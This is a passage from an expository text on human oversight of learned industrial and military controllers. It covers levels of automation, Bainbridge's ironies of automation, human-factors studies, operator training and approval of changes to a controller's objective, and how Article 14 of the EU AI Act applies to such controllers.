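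$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose an operator looks at the cooling display every ten minutes, then needs five minutes to work out what is wrong and one minute to switch to the old rules. In the worst case, the operator finishes switching 16 minutes after the problem starts, and the controller sends three more sets of commands in that time.

### Who moved up

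The physicists on DIII-D choose the targets before a discharge, as they did with the old controllers. Military commanders also set missions long before anyone trained a policy to fly. These people were already setting goals, which is the role learned control is supposed to raise them to, though it may give them more choice.

The facility managers at the Trane sites came closest to taking a higher-level role in control. They had to state limits that they had never needed to write down, and the controller then had to stay within them. Google's operators also set limits in advance, but in both cases designers decided what the controller should optimise within those limits.

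The Yokkaichi operators used to decide how much steam a steadier level was worth. The people who trained the policy took over most of that decision when they wrote it into a reward function. The operators influenced it during the six-month review, but once the policy was running they could only watch it or switch it off.

### Levels of automation

The usual way to describe such changes is with a ten-point scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people and computers could share control of remote underwater vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

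Google's system went from about level 4 in 2016 to about level 7 in 2018. A single level doesn't show how automation differs between stages of a task. Software may do nearly all the work of interpreting sensors, for example, while a person still makes every decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore grades four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

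| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi before RL | Instruments | Operator | Operator | Operator, through the control system |
| Google, 2016 | Software | Software | Software proposes, operator decides | Operator |
| Google, 2018 | Software | Software | Software, within operators' limits | Software |
| Gripen E, firing a missile | Software | Software | Software proposes, pilot decides | Pilot |

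Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to choose a level of automation for each stage mainly by its effects on people: workload, awareness of the situation, excessive trust in the automation, and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

Both scales describe who handles a decision when it comes up. They leave out who wrote the objective months earlier, which may matter more for a learned policy than any of the four stages. Two plants could have identical rows in the table even if operators at one had approved the reward and those at the other had never seen it.

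### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation can make an operator's job harder by taking away its easy parts. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks suit a person.
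2. The operator now has to take over when the automation fails. That requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, whereas under an inexperienced one it swings around the target. After years of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
3. Unusual faults also require an understanding of the process. People build this up by acting and seeing what happens, and they recall it less easily if they rarely use it. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace it.
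4. The operator needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must decide with much less information.
5. Monitoring is difficult in itself. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to do it for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.
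6. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. The computer works too fast and weighs too many factors for that, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Operators usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

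Bainbridge's argument is persuasive but contains few measurements. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory studies of displays where almost nothing happened, and a control room with frequent alarms is different. She says frequent alarms keep operators in practice. The point about lost skill also doesn't apply to TCV, where nobody ever steered the plasma by hand.

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. That concern applies well to the Yokkaichi column, where some operators may belong to that generation after four years under the policy. She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present. The Yokkaichi operators who telephoned to ask whether they could stop the AI seem to have had a similar wish but less freedom to act on it.

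### What experiments have found

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on how people are affected as software takes over more of a task. In routine operation, performance improved and workload fell. However, situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next, got worse, as did performance after the automation failed.

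The losses were most likely once software moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Google's software was already choosing actions in 2016, although operators still carried out every recommendation. Having a person carry out the action may therefore protect their awareness less than it appears to.

Automation can reduce drivers' workload, but its effect on their awareness of the road depends on what they do with the time they gain. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) pooled simulator and road studies in which drivers rated their workload from 0 to 100. The average was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car also steered. Drivers who looked out for hazards could be more aware of the road with automation than without it, while those who turned to other tasks were less aware. Vasta and Biondi (2025),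 in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of partial automation found about the same workload as in manual driving.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) examined a division of work similar to the one in the Gripen flights. Under partial automation, a computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon, while under full automation the computer also made the release decision. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation, and the paper gives this as a reason to leave weapon release to them. The result adds a performance argument to the ethical one for giving people a decision to make, but it doesn't show that one pilot could do the same for four aircraft.

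Older simulator work also gives mixed results. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were bad and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency.

Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose a plant costs 10 units an hour to run by hand and 8 with automation. Practised operators would limit the cost of a failure to 500 units, but operators who are out of practice would let it reach 3,000.

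| Failures | Practised operators | Operators out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 8.5 per hour | 11 per hour |
| One per 5,000 hours | 8.1 per hour | 8.6 per hour |

If failures are frequent, automation saves money only when operators stay in practice. It saves money even without that practice if failures are rare, but an operator may then go years without encountering one.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such predictions hold in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory tasks. This is a fair objection to applying the 18 experiments directly to a chemical plant. It doesn't show that operators there keep their skills, but testing them could show whether they do.

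These studies concern conventional automation, and the accounts of the six cases include no comparable experiment with a learned controller. Researchers could run one in a plant simulator by having some operators supervise a PID loop and others a learned policy, introducing the same faults under both, and measuring how quickly each group noticed the faults and how well it recovered.

### What a learned policy adds to the problem

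An operator who doubts a fixed rule can look it up. If the sequence of operations specifies a temperature for the tower water, anyone can check whether the water is at that temperature. Bainbridge recommended that a computer whose decisions people must check should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace where the disagreement begins. A neural network doesn't provide steps that an operator can follow. MPC with a detailed model can also be hard to follow, but an engineer can at least inspect its objective and its forecast.

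A learned policy is also more likely to do something unfamiliar, and good and bad surprises can look alike. Google's system saved energy by making unusually cold water in winter, while the policy at the ETA Research Factory kept switching its heat store back and forth to little benefit. An operator who vetoed every surprise would have lost Google's savings, but one who had learned to trust surprises would have let the switching continue. In both cases, people needed measurements over days to tell whether the behavior was useful.

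Operators learn how a controller behaves by watching it, and retraining can change that behavior. A PID loop behaves the same way until someone retunes it, but BCOOLER's networks changed every day, which makes roughly 90 versions over a three-month trial. Most of the changes were probably small, but an operator returning from a two-week holiday would have faced a controller with 14 unexplained updates.

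Learned controllers can hide faults too. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control. When BCOOLER corrected for a chiller's drifting sensor, an operator watching only the main pipe would have seen nothing wrong. For the same reason, Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously instead of degrading gradually. Policies trained on a wide range of conditions tend to degrade gradually, which is good for the plant but makes changes harder for an operator to notice.

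### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation helps during operation only if a person has time to read it. The Shapley analysis on DIII-D estimated how much each measurement had mattered. Physicists can use it to plan the next discharge, but a 400-millisecond warning is too short for anyone to read it.

Operators of a slower plant can see and decide more. Bainbridge cites a list by Thompson of the advice a computer can give: the causes of a problem, their relative importance, the actions available, and how to carry them out. BCOOLER could fairly easily show the available actions, because it compares alternatives before it acts. A display could show that the chosen setting is expected to use 510 kW, that the next best is expected to use 530 kW, and that a third was ruled out because the water might get too warm. An operator can challenge that comparison much more easily than a ranking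 of inputs. The forecasts could still be wrong, and a clear display might make them look more reliable than they are.

People remember information better when they have had to think about it. Bainbridge therefore wondered whether a display that makes everything easy to take in would leave operators knowing less about the process when they needed that knowledge.

When harmful commands are rare, most of a confidence display's warnings can be false. Suppose that one command in 3,000 is harmful, and that a warning appears for 95% of harmful commands and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 30,000 commands, 10 are harmful, and the display warns of nine or ten of them. It also warns of about 300 harmless ones, so only about 3% of the warnings are genuine. At one command every 15 minutes, the operator would get about one warning a day and would probably stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold for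 a warning would reduce the false warnings, but the display would then miss more of the harmful commands.

### Practice in manual control

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't practical. If operators ran the Yokkaichi column by hand for one hour of an eight-hour shift, and steam use returned to its old level during that hour, a 40% saving would shrink to 35%. That seems a small loss if it keeps the operators, who are the only backup, able to run the column, though a company would also have to consider the risk of a mistake during practice.

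Operators of fast machines would have to practice in a simulator. Older automation often came without one, but designers of RL controllers have usually built one to train the policy, and operators could use it too. They would also learn from its errors: if a simulated column responds too quickly to steam, an operator trained on it would learn the wrong timing, just as a policy would.

Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, but simulators can teach operators the basic behaviour of a process and general strategies for diagnosing faults. She considers it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Practising manual control also can't help with tasks that people were always too slow to do.

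### Approving changes to the objective

Operators could also have a formal say in what the policy optimises. This works however fast the policy acts, because they give their approval before the run. The US Department of Defense's directive already requires a new review of some changes to a weapon's algorithms, but by senior officials rather than the weapon's operators.

For the column, the designers might show operators that a new version allows level errors of 4%, up from 2% in the old one, and uses 5% less steam in return. They could replay a recorded rainy day in the simulator to show what each version would have done. Operators are good at judging particular situations, as the Trane facility managers were, so they would probably learn more from a replay than from the reward formula.

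Approval can miss problems. The flaws in the cooling plants' constraints became apparent only when BCOOLER had to operate within them, and a busy operator may sign whatever the designer presents. A policy can also change a great deal when designers retrain it on the same objective, so operators would need to see changes in behaviour as well as in the written reward. With daily retraining, they could do this only if software compared each new version with the last on a fixed set of situations and showed them the large differences.

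### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
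- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to override or reverse what it has done;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build the oversight measures in or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. The article therefore doesn't require a person to check every command, which would be impossible on a fast machine, or require anyone to test whether operators still have the skill to take over. A stop button is little help at a plant like Yokkaichi, because someone has to control two valves once the system stops.

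Few of the controllers described here would fall under Article 14. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and those developed solely for scientific research. For industrial control, coverage depends mainly on whether the AI is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, defines this as a component that prevents or reduces risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

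A safety component can be high-risk under the Act if it is used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). It can also be high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as a lift or pressure equipment, that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent safety assessment.

Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page suggest which systems count as high-risk. Software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre does, but software that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid does not, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A cooling controller like Google's, with separate limits in the local control system, would probably not be high-risk either. The same might be true of a column like the one at Yokkaichi,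 since chemical production isn't in the Annex III list and independent interlocks protect the plant. But if a policy error could still cause a release of flammable butadiene, it would be harder to argue that the policy only optimises performance.

Keeping the safety functions separate is good engineering, but it may also exempt the learned controller from the oversight rules. If it does, operators have no right under Article 14 to an interface they can understand, even though a controller that only saves energy can still leave them out of practice at running the system themselves.

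The 2026 amendment also postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A design change is fairly easy to recognise in a conventional controller, but when designers retrain a policy every night, companies and regulators will have to decide how much its behaviour must change before it counts as a new design.
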